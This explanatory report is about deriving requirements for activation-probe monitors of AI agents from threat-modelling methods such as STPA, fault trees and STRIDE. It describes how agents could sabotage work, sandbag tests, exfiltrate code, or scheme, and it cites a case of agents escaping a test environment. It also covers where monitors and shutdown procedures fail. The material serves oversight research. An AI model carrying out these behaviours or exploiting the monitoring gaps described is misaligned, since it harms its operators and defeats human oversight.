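# Deriving requirements for internal-state monitors from structured threat models

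## What internal-state monitors are and what a requirement for one must say

An internal-state monitor is a detector that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes text, and raises an alarm when those numbers suggest dangerous behaviour. Most monitors on AI systems read text instead. In the usual arrangement, one advanced AI system reviews the actions of another and the reasoning text the second system writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The monitored systems are mostly agents, language models that work through long tasks largely on their own, running code and using other software.

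UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes good monitoring as letting an overseer detect that a system has made a mistake, attempted something unauthorised, or started on a strategy that nobody approved. The alarm then triggers an automated safeguard or brings in a human reviewer. The primer also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. This is a good reason to write down in advance what a monitor must catch, how quickly and how often. Without these requirements, a team can't tell later whether the monitor works. The requirements can come from a threat model, which is a structured account of what could go wrong, by whose action and by what steps.

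### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Activations carry a lot of information about what the model is doing, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), nobody can easily decode them by inspection.

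A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, and the simplest is the linear probe. It holds one weight for each number in the activation. To score a token, it multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the activation, w the weights, d the length of the list and b the constant. The sigmoid function then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if this value exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.8, 0.3 and −1 and a constant of zero. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.69. The monitor would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

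To set the weights, engineers run the model on texts they have labelled harmful or harmless, store the activations, and adjust the weights until the two groups' scores are as far apart as possible. A simpler method that often works nearly as well is to use the difference between the two groups' average activations as the weights.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, for image-recognition networks. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces their later development. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed even on simple negation. The probes had perhaps learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data. Later probes did better, and by 2024 Bürger and colleagues could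 tell unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy using a single layer of a small model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) uses this result to explain the technique.

The use of probes as alarms for a model acting against its users goes back largely to a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company had deliberately built "sleeper agents", models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers derived the probe's direction from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and the same question answered with "yes". They ran both through the model, took the activations at the final token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other. Neither text mentioned years, code or security, yet when new prompts were scored along that direction,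 a prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour outscored a harmless one 99.3% of the time. The score depended only on the prompt, so it was available before the model began its response.

The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper training, which is reassuring. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%. The planted behaviour was evidently so prominent in the activations that even a lucky random direction could detect it, and the researchers suspected that planting it might have made it so prominent. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would be as easy to read.

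Other readers differ mainly in how much of the activation they use and in what form:

- Pooling probes combine the scores of many tokens into one, by a plain average, by an average with learned weights, or by taking the highest score over short windows of text. Some also combine layers; the probe that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained to detect lies reads six layers at once.
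- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses an activation as a few active features out of a very large dictionary, and a probe can then read the features. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared this with a "prompted" probe, for which one adds a question such as whether the passage contains violence and reads the activations that follow. They preferred the prompted probe wherever the extra computing was affordable.
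- Natural language autoencoders put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions tend to get the theme right and can get the details wrong, naming, for example, a king whom the text never mentions. That makes them more useful to an investigator than as an alarm.

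### Why read activations when there is text to read

The most obvious reason to use a probe is cost. Having a second model of similar ability read everything the first one handles can double the bill, whereas a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks and now runs on its public model. The best of them performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe's result was uncertain to a language model gave a lower error than either method alone, though with wide error bars. These savings come at run time, and Tillman and Mossing point out that a probe may first need a lot of labelled data. A service may also need many probes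 running side by side, so *GateWatch* (2026) argues that each must be small, fast and accurate, with decisions that can be explained.

Activations also exist before the text they lead to, so a probe can in principle stop an action that a text monitor could detect only after the model had written it out. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes this case for training, where a live alarm lets engineers pause a run when the model is gaming its task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

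The reason that has gained most weight in 2026 is that written reasoning, or chain of thought, may become harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors with access to chain of thought beat monitors that saw only actions. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, had already cautioned that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they led the researchers to expect that models will become harder to monitor this way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill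 and colleagues at AISI report from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

There is some evidence that internal-state monitors can catch part of what text monitors miss. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations suggested it believed it was being evaluated, though its text didn't mention this. Goodfire reports that probes caught cheating that a monitor of written reasoning had missed. Text monitors are still useful, since people and models can evade both kinds of monitor. Running both helps to the extent that they fail on different cases.

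### An illustrative deployment, and three things to fear from it

The examples from here on use one invented deployment, in which an organisation runs a coding agent for its own engineers. The agent can read a private code repository and handles 10,000 sessions a day, each with 20 steps. A step consists of reasoning, a command and the command's result. A probe that scores every step therefore produces 200,000 scores a day.

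Sabotage means deliberately damaging the work or systems a model was given. For example, an engineer asks the illustrative agent to repair the billing software, and the agent does so but knowingly adds a fault that will corrupt the accounts. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test. For example, the organisation tests how well the agent finds security holes before giving it wider access, and the agent reports fewer than it could. Exfiltration means moving protected data or model weights out of the organisation, as when the agent copies part of the private repository to an outside server.

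The first two definitions apply only when the model acts deliberately, and the output alone may not show whether it did. A planted fault and an accidental bug can be the same line of code, and a withheld answer looks exactly like a wrong one. In exfiltration, however, the copy leaves a trace whatever the model computed while making it, and ordinary security tools can often detect that trace.

### Counting hits and false alarms

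Suppose the organisation tests a monitor at two thresholds on 100 sessions that contain harmful behaviour and 10,000 that do not. The counts are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 9,990 |

Recall is the share of real harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90% at the lower threshold and 60% at the higher. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 2% and 0.1%. Both rows describe the same probe. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more harmful cases, so a recall figure is almost meaningless without its false-positive rate. High recall can bring many false positives. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes for mistakes in the way models call outside software,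 and set the threshold to catch 90% of them. The probes then also flagged roughly 34% of the correct calls on models with about 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60% on models with about 8 billion.

Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The 99.3% reported for the sleeper-agent probe was an AUROC. AUROC is useful for comparing probes but is a poor basis for a requirement. A monitor would have an AUROC of 99% if 1% of harmless sessions scored above every harmful one and the other 99% scored below every harmful one. In the illustrative deployment, that 1% is about 100 sessions a day, and any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful session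 would also flag all of them for review.

### From a wish to a requirement

"Detect deception" is too vague to be a requirement. No test could show that a monitor had failed it, because it leaves open what counts as deception, which sessions are covered, how soon the monitor must detect deception and how many errors are allowed. It may also target the wrong behavior. An agent can copy a repository to an outside server without stating a falsehood, so even a flawless lie detector could miss the theft.

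A testable requirement has seven fields. The table shows them for exfiltration by the illustrative coding agent. The numbers are placeholders, and the organisation would have to replace them with figures derived from the loss it fears.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The agent prepares to send contents of the private repository outside the organisation |
| Place | Every step of every session with access to the repository |
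| Deadline | Before the command runs, so that the system can hold it for a reviewer |
| Recall | At least 80%, with 95% confidence |
| False-alarm limit | At most 0.1% of harmless sessions, or about 10 a day |
| Test population | Held-out sessions that match real ones in length, task and tools |
| Exclusions | Sabotage and sandbagging; agents that run outside this service |

An alarm can prevent a loss only if it meets the deadline. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that the monitor it has since deployed, which reads written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have given a person ample time to step in. When a single command copies a repository,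 the time to act may be under a second, which rules out slow monitors however accurate they are.

A requirement must state a confidence level for recall because tests are small. A monitor that flags 90 of 100 harmful test sessions has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. The requirement must also state the alarm unit for the false-alarm limit, such as a session or a step. In the illustrative deployment, a 1% limit allows 100 false alarms a day if the unit is a session and 2,000 if it is a step.

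The test population is the field that people most easily leave out of a requirement. In the Gemini work, Kramár and colleagues trained a plain linear probe on short prompts. With the same weights and threshold, it missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of very long ones. The probe would therefore meet a requirement of "recall of at least 80%" on short prompts and fail it on very long ones, but the requirement doesn't specify prompt length. A different way of pooling the tokens cut the miss rate on long prompts to 3.03%, still without training on any, but a team would look for that remedy only if its requirement had named long prompts.

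A requirement should state where the monitor runs and what it excludes, which together show what it leaves unmonitored. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims that an independent evaluator could test inside an AI company, the first being that monitors run across every internal deployment. That claim is about the whole set of monitors. The requirement for a single monitor should state its narrower coverage and, for each exclusion, identify what else covers the gap or say that nothing does. The example monitor above does not cover sabotage, so an organisation concerned about sabotage has to write a second requirement for it.

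## Choosing a threat-modelling method

A threat-modelling method is a routine for producing a threat model that other people can check. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), from the US research non-profit MITRE and the industry consortium MDIC, organises the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough. Methods differ mainly in how the team works out what can go wrong. Each method helps fill in only some of the seven fields of a monitor requirement.

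### The model as an insider

Before choosing a method, a team has to decide whose actions it is worried about. The illustrative coding agent has permission to read the private repository and runs commands all day, whereas many security methods assume an outsider who is trying to get in. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies and other high-stakes users should treat such a model as an insider risk, as they already treat staff. A model can meet both elements of the official US definition, which are authorised access and harm that the insider does with it, "wittingly or unwittingly". However, most existing insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model.

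Pistillo and colleagues also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which overstates the similarity. An organisation can read a model's activations and put the same model through a thousand staged tests, but it can't do either with an employee. All 10,000 daily sessions in the illustrative deployment also run on one model, so a harmful tendency could show up in many of them at once.

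The word "unwittingly" matters more for a monitor. Sabotage and sandbagging are deliberate by definition, but insider risk includes carelessness and mistakes, which may be most of what a monitor finds. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that when Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks, most of the events its monitor flagged did not come from adversarial intent. Many came from agents that misread a request or were overeager to fulfil it. A team that wants a monitor only for deliberate harm should therefore list accidents among the exclusions.

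### Methods from security

STRIDE is a common place to begin. The team first draws a data-flow diagram showing the system's processes, data stores and outside parties, the data that pass between them, and the "trust boundaries" where data move from one zone of trust into another. It then checks the diagram for six categories of threat, whose initials give the method its name: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access one shouldn't have). The team ends up with a table of threats, each tied to one element of the diagram.

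For the illustrative agent, "information disclosure" on the connection to the outside network covers exfiltration, and "tampering" with the repository covers sabotage. Sandbagging fits none of the STRIDE categories well, since an agent that holds back in a test doesn't alter data or access anything it shouldn't. MITRE and MDIC suggest that a team short of time look first at data crossing a trust boundary, but this shortcut suits outsiders better than insiders. If the diagram puts the agent and the repository on the same side of the boundary, the team could miss a fault that the agent plants in the repository.

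An attack tree shows how one threat leads to another, which a STRIDE table doesn't. The team writes the outcome it fears at the top and works down through the steps that lead there, marking where an attacker needs every step and where any one is enough. In the illustrative deployment, the top might be "repository contents reach an outside server", with reading the files and sending them as the two steps below it. A monitor could look for either step, but the alarm has to come before the sending finishes. MITRE and MDIC recommend building trees from threats found with STRIDE. They also warn that trees take considerable expertise and that attackers don't have to follow them.

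Teams without that expertise can use ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what real attackers have done. It is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, meaning a goal such as collecting data or getting it out, and the entries below are techniques for reaching that goal. A team starts with a description of its system, lists the relevant techniques, and marks which ones its safeguards would detect. For the illustrative agent, the team would work down the "collection" and "exfiltration" columns and note whether a probe, a text monitor or a network tool covers each technique. But the catalogue records attacks on ordinary computer networks, and it has no column for failing a test on purpose. Google DeepMind has modelled a taxonomy for AI agents on ATT&CK, and Shah and Flynn explain that it treats an untrusted agent as a potential insider threat.

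### Methods from safety engineering

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a process to the whole. The team maps the process, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number". If the illustrative team scores "the agent's repair to the billing software introduces a fault" at 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for difficulty of detection, the failure's risk priority number is 192.

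The third score is useful here because it shows where a monitor would add most, but the product of the scores is not useful. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that such scores only rank things, so multiplying them is mathematically invalid. For example, one more point for probability would raise the billing fault from 192 to 256, while one more point for severity would raise it only to 216, and nothing about the fault explains the difference. Shebl and colleagues also checked the analyses of two hospital teams that had used FMEA on the handling of two antibiotics. Neither team had listed skipped doses, the failure that staff most often reported.

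A fault tree looks like an attack tree, with the unwanted outcome at the top, but engineers assign a probability to each branch and combine these to calculate the probability of that outcome. For the illustrative agent, the inputs would be how often the probe misses an attempted theft and how often the network filter fails to block one. The output would be the share of attempts that succeed. Fault trees are often used with FMEA. In the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, nine of the 11 radiotherapy studies that used fault trees also used FMEA.

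Both methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces this approach back to the 1940s. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed much later, treats an accident as a control problem. The team names the losses it won't accept and the hazards that lead to them, maps who controls what and with what feedback, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out loss scenarios, which describe what could cause those actions. A command is an unsafe control action if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or continuing it for the wrong duration leads to a hazard.

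In the illustrative deployment, "stop the session" is such a command, and it is unsafe if the security team gives it after the copy has left. In one loss scenario, the alarm arrives at night and waits in a queue until morning. A requirement that names the deadline and the person on call might prevent this delay, but a better probe would not.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a very similar case, an AI company's internal research agent that has access to a code repository. In one of the loss scenarios, staff detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because a high-priority project needs it. In another, the system orders a reset of the agent's memory, but a bug leaves the memory intact and nobody has arranged to check that the reset worked. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, but the method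 does give monitoring a definite role, which is to supply feedback that a controller would otherwise lack.

Researchers disagree about how far STPA needs adapting to AI. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three systems, including a warning tool for infections in premature babies, and found that its main steps carried over but needed adjusting for models that nobody can fully inspect. A security variant, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate causes to the loss scenarios, such as an agent working against its overseers. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, consider the basic method equally suitable for security losses, so a team need not treat the variant as a separate choice.

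| Method | Fields it helps to fill | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRIDE | Place, exclusions | Every threat has a position on the diagram, and positions without a monitor stand out |
| Attack tree | Behaviour, deadline | The paths name the steps and their order |
| ATT&CK-style matrix | Behaviour, test population, exclusions | Each technique becomes either a test case or a recorded gap |
| FMEA | Behaviour, place | The list goes step by step and marks failures that are hard to notice |
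| Fault tree | Recall | The probabilities show how many misses the other safeguards can absorb |
| STPA | Place, deadline, exclusions | The control map shows who must act on an alarm and which losses no alarm would prevent |

The false-alarm limit is missing from the table because it depends mostly on how many alarms the reviewers can handle, which the organisation has to measure for itself.

### Three methods applied to one coding agent

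In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) had to choose a threat-modelling method for a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models. They based their description of the company on safety frameworks, risk reports and other public documents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

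Carlucci and colleagues decided against quantifying the risk of loss of control. Quantitative risk modelling splits a threat into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the results. Researchers have done this for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, where ATT&CK supplies the steps and decades of threat intelligence inform the estimates. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of the procedure fails for loss of control, because no established framework divides the threat into quantifiable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of whether models are inclined to misbehave are still too immature to rely on.

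Next they rejected most of the older qualitative methods. They ruled out fault trees, event trees (which follow one event forward to its possible outcomes) and bow-tie analysis (which puts causes on one side of a central event and consequences on the other). All three trace accidents to broken parts and assume a clear triggering event, but harm can come from working parts that interact badly, and a gradual loss of control may have no trigger. They also ruled out the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts use guide words such as "late" or "reverse" to find deviations at each step of a process, because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose and doesn't account for an adversary. They thought FMEA was too tied to the failure of one component at a time.

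They chose three methods instead. With the first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), they read the public documents as a plan for running the company and recorded about 50 gaps. Four important responsibilities had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a model. The documents described controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the policies that these controls enforce. One named role could temporarily expand a deployment before an audit, but no equivalent role could shrink it. These gaps are in the public documents, and a company may have filled them privately.

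STPA, the second method, revealed problems of delay. In the main example, the safety team shuts down an instance of the AI after it has produced harmful output. This can happen without any component failing, for example if the team sees the need in time but has to wait for the company's decision procedure, or if the warning sits in a queue.

The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for finding harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people work, even when every control does what its designers intended. It produced four patterns:

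- Safeguards loosen together. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, all under the same pressure to get work done.
- An upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitor remains calibrated to the old model.
- The agent's code fills the codebase, so that tests and reviewers increasingly judge its new work against its old work.
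- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and end up checking the code against the explanation.

Model upgrades are a more serious problem for an internal-state monitor than for a text monitor. A text monitor can still read what a new model writes, but a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations and may be useless on its successor. A requirement should therefore specify the model version and include a new test after every change to the model. Carlucci and colleagues also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing agent sessions after they end, so the monitor's score may reach a code reviewer when the code is already in use.

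The analysis has limits, most of which the paper states. It relies on documents about how companies are supposed to operate, though FRAM calls for watching people at work. Language models drafted some of the scenarios, and the paper presents the results as candidates, not a complete list. It also does not rank its findings, leaving that to a developer that has incident records and data on its reviewers' workload.

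### Testing the case against fault trees

The objection about interactions is sound. Suppose that in the illustrative deployment the probe misses 20% of attempts to send out repository contents and the network filter fails to block 10%. A simple fault tree multiplies the two rates, giving an estimate that 2% of attempts succeed. But this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the probe misses every attempt that gets past the filter, 10% succeed. An engineer can add this dependence to the tree, but only after noticing it. STPA makes noticing it more likely, because the control map would show, for instance, that one overworked team maintains both safeguards.

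STPA, by contrast, could not have produced either percentage, because it is a hazard analysis and not a risk assessment. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* notes this among the method's possible limitations. A list of loss scenarios also can't be used to calculate the minimum recall the probe needs. With the simple tree, if the organisation will tolerate 1% of attempts succeeding, the probe can miss at most 10%, so its recall must be at least 90%.

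The objection to using numbers is weaker here because the calculation assumes that a model attempts a theft. Nobody knows how often that will happen, but the calculation doesn't require an estimate. The other two inputs are failure rates of safeguards, which engineers can estimate by staging attempts. MITRE and MDIC likewise advise against assigning probabilities to human attacks, since no effective technique exists for estimating them. That warning applies fully to the likelihood of an attack but less to the failure rate of a tested safeguard, though a model trying to avoid detection may evade monitors more often than staged attempts suggest.

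Only some losses have a clear trigger. Copying a repository to an outside server has one, often a single command. A codebase that slowly fills with an agent's habits has none, so a fault tree would be a poor way to study it.

The case against HAZOP is the weakest. Carlucci and colleagues fault it for leaving out adversaries, yet they acknowledge that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. They included FRAM anyway because it exposed drift, and a similar exception might have been justified for HAZOP.

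Direct comparisons of hazard-analysis methods have not consistently favoured one. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies of autonomous ships that found STPA best at covering the most important hazards, and a study of automatic braking in cars that found advantages and disadvantages in each of STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared STPA with two other systems-based methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them.

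### Combining the methods

For a monitor requirement, it is best to begin with STPA and add a fault tree once there is something specific to calculate. STPA starts from losses, which keeps the team from spending its time on whatever is easiest to imagine. An industrial case study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) offers some support for this order. It compared a technique that considers risk first with one that considers it last. The risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats, although they were no more productive at finding them. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

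Once the team has a first list, it can go through STRIDE's categories or an ATT&CK-style matrix to see what it has overlooked. It then draws a fault tree only for the paths that a monitor is meant to interrupt, and uses the STPA control map to look for safeguards that could fail together. FRAM-style questions come last because they concern what happens to the monitor after a few months of use. This is more work than any single method, but the effort need not be prohibitive. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects. Had they done the analysis at the outset, there would probably have been at least four fewer major incidents.

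A published threat map can save some of the effort. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out, in a compact and a detailed view, how the use of AI to automate AI research could end in loss of control. The central fear is that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its developer's, passes its misalignment on to the systems it helps to build. The map applies under three conditions:

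- The developer uses the system for AI research and development.
- The system is highly capable, though not so capable that it carries out every action perfectly or unnoticed.
- The system is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning that it takes covert action towards goals its developer doesn't share.

The map covers only pathways that the AI carries out without human involvement. Before borrowing from it, a team should check that its conditions fit their case. The illustrative agent would fit only if it works on AI development at an organisation that develops AI. The map also assumes that the model is scheming. A team can't confirm this in advance, since a scheming model would try to hide it, but the assumption is reasonable for a monitor meant to catch one. The map therefore leaves out honest mistakes and human accomplices, and a team that worries about these has to add them from another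 source.

### When two analysts produce two lists

All of these methods rely on judgement, so two analysts studying the same system will probably list different hazards. The monitor requirements would then depend partly on who did the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards, but say this is normal for qualitative safety methods, which are meant to make judgements auditable, not eliminate them. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the most appropriate basis when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe.

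The reply about auditing is incomplete, because a reviewer can question an entry on the list but may never think of one that is missing. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two matched groups of five people examine the same blood-thinning clinic. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks, while the other used a structured brainstorming method and found 61. Counting partial matches as half, each group found only about a third of the other's risks. If each also found about a third of all the risks, the clinic had roughly 190, and about 80 were on neither list.

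Part of the gap may come from the methods, or from the time allowed, which was six hours for FMEA and two for brainstorming. But Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test in which both groups used FMEA on the same process. The groups mapped the process in similar ways and still identified few of the same risks.

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals performed poorly with another systems-based method, and that combining their analyses improved validity significantly. The illustrative organisation could have two people work separately, then merge their results. Suppose one lists 20 loss scenarios and the other 24, with 12 in common. The same reasoning gives an estimated total of 20 × 24 ÷ 12 = 40. The merged list has 32, so about eight are probably still missing, and the team can record that number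 beside the monitor's exclusions. The true number missing is likely to be higher, because scenarios that are obvious to one analyst tend to be obvious to the other.

The two analysts should also each draw their own diagrams. Both groups at the clinic worked from the same chart of the clinic's tasks, which did not extend beyond the service, and both largely missed the communication problems with family doctors and other services that earlier investigations had identified as a key source of risk.

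## From a loss to a list of behaviours to detect

A detection duty specifies a behaviour that a monitor must detect, where to look for it, how soon the alarm must be raised and what response the alarm triggers. STPA leads to these duties in four stages, set out in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook. Mylius applied all four to the theft of code by an AI agent.

### From stolen code to a late shutdown

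The research agent in Mylius's study can use a web browser and the code repository, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The scenario comes from Korbak and colleagues, who sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) for such an agent.

In the first stage the analyst names the losses. Mylius lists six for the company, including lost productivity, lost reputation and legal trouble, and follows only the "unauthorised loss of intellectual property". The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. An organisation has more control over a hazard than over the resulting loss. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can't control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city but can control the release of the material. Similarly, an AI company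 has some control over whether its code gets out, but none over what a thief does with it. Mylius follows the hazard "LLM agent transmits sensitive data to external entities".

Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities. This mostly rewords the hazard, and it gives a monitor nothing to do, since a monitor can't make an agent behave. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints that begin with "if", and detection duties come from these. For example, if two aircraft come too close, someone must detect this and prevent a collision. For stolen code, the equivalent is that if the agent starts to transmit sensitive data, the company must detect this and stop the transfer before it finishes.

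A hazard's wording can exclude relevant cases. The handbook advises against naming a component, because this narrows the search for causes too early, but Mylius's hazard names the agent as the sender. Read literally, it doesn't cover an agent that changes a setting so that an outsider can fetch the code. Mylius probably covers this case with a separate hazard for unauthorised communication channels, but lists 18 hazards in total, while the handbook suggests no more than about seven to ten. A single hazard, "Protected code leaves the company's control", would cover both cases.

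In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure, in which commands run down and feedback runs up. Each controller, whether a person or a program, bases its decisions on a "process model", its current picture of what it controls. Mylius's diagram connects the agent with its user, two monitoring models, a human auditor, the software that passes messages among them, and the "blue team" that maintains the safeguards.

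The third stage takes each command in the diagram and looks for four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the blue team's command to shut down the deployment, Mylius found one of each:

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The team does not shut down the deployment when exfiltration occurs |
| Given when it should not be | The team shuts it down when no exfiltration has occurred |
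| Given at the wrong time | The team delays the shutdown after an exfiltration attempt |
| Lasts for the wrong time | The team keeps it shut down too long after finishing the investigation |

Shutting down an innocent agent presumably counts as unsafe because lost productivity is one of the six losses, so the analysis includes the harm from false alarms from the start. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but the proof can only cover the ways a known command can go wrong. If the analyst leaves a command off the diagram, nobody will examine it.

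In the fourth stage the analyst explains why an unsafe control action would happen. One complete chain from the study runs as follows:

- **Loss:** the company loses intellectual property without authorisation.
- **Hazard:** the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities.
- **Constraint:** the agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities.
- **Unsafe control action:** the blue team delays shutting down the deployment after an exfiltration attempt.
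- **Loss scenario:** the team detects the attempt but keeps the agent running, under pressure to finish high-priority research.

Mylius gives four causes for this scenario. The company's research goals conflict with its security rules, the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will prevent the theft, security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders, and decision-makers underestimate the damage. The agent therefore carries on under closer monitoring, and the theft succeeds.

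Mylius concludes from this and three other scenarios that STPA can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and that addressing them would strengthen the original safety case. This is weak evidence for the method, since Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius also presents the study as a demonstration. It starts from an existing list of hazards, leaves out everything before deployment, and explores four unsafe control actions that Mylius picked for variety, not importance. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers.

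Mylius also expects that breaking the analysis into small, traceable steps will let language models do more of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to tools of this kind and found hazards in them, such as a model call that nobody logs and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A further problem is that the language model drafting a list of detection duties may be the same model that the monitor will watch. Carlucci and colleagues include a constraint that would forbid this by requiring the company to establish and maintain its monitoring tools independently of the system they evaluate.

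### Which scenarios a monitor can prevent

In Mylius's chain the blue team has already detected the attempt, so a more accurate monitor would have changed nothing. A team writing detection duties needs to separate scenarios like this from those in which the monitor matters. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts loss scenarios into four classes according to where the control loop goes wrong. For the command "stop the session" in the illustrative deployment, they would be:

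- **Decision:** the security team receives a correct alarm and still doesn't stop the session in time.
- **Feedback:** the alarm is missing, late or wrong.
- **Command path:** the team orders a stop, but the order never takes effect.
- **Controlled process:** the order takes effect on the session, but the transfer continues.

A monitor can fix only the feedback failures. Carlucci and colleagues used the same four classes for about 250 loss scenarios, which they condensed into 35 general patterns. They classed ten of the patterns as failures of decision, nine of feedback, seven of the command path and nine of the controlled process. These counts don't show how likely or serious each pattern is, but an organisation that improved only its monitor would leave about three-quarters of the patterns unchanged.

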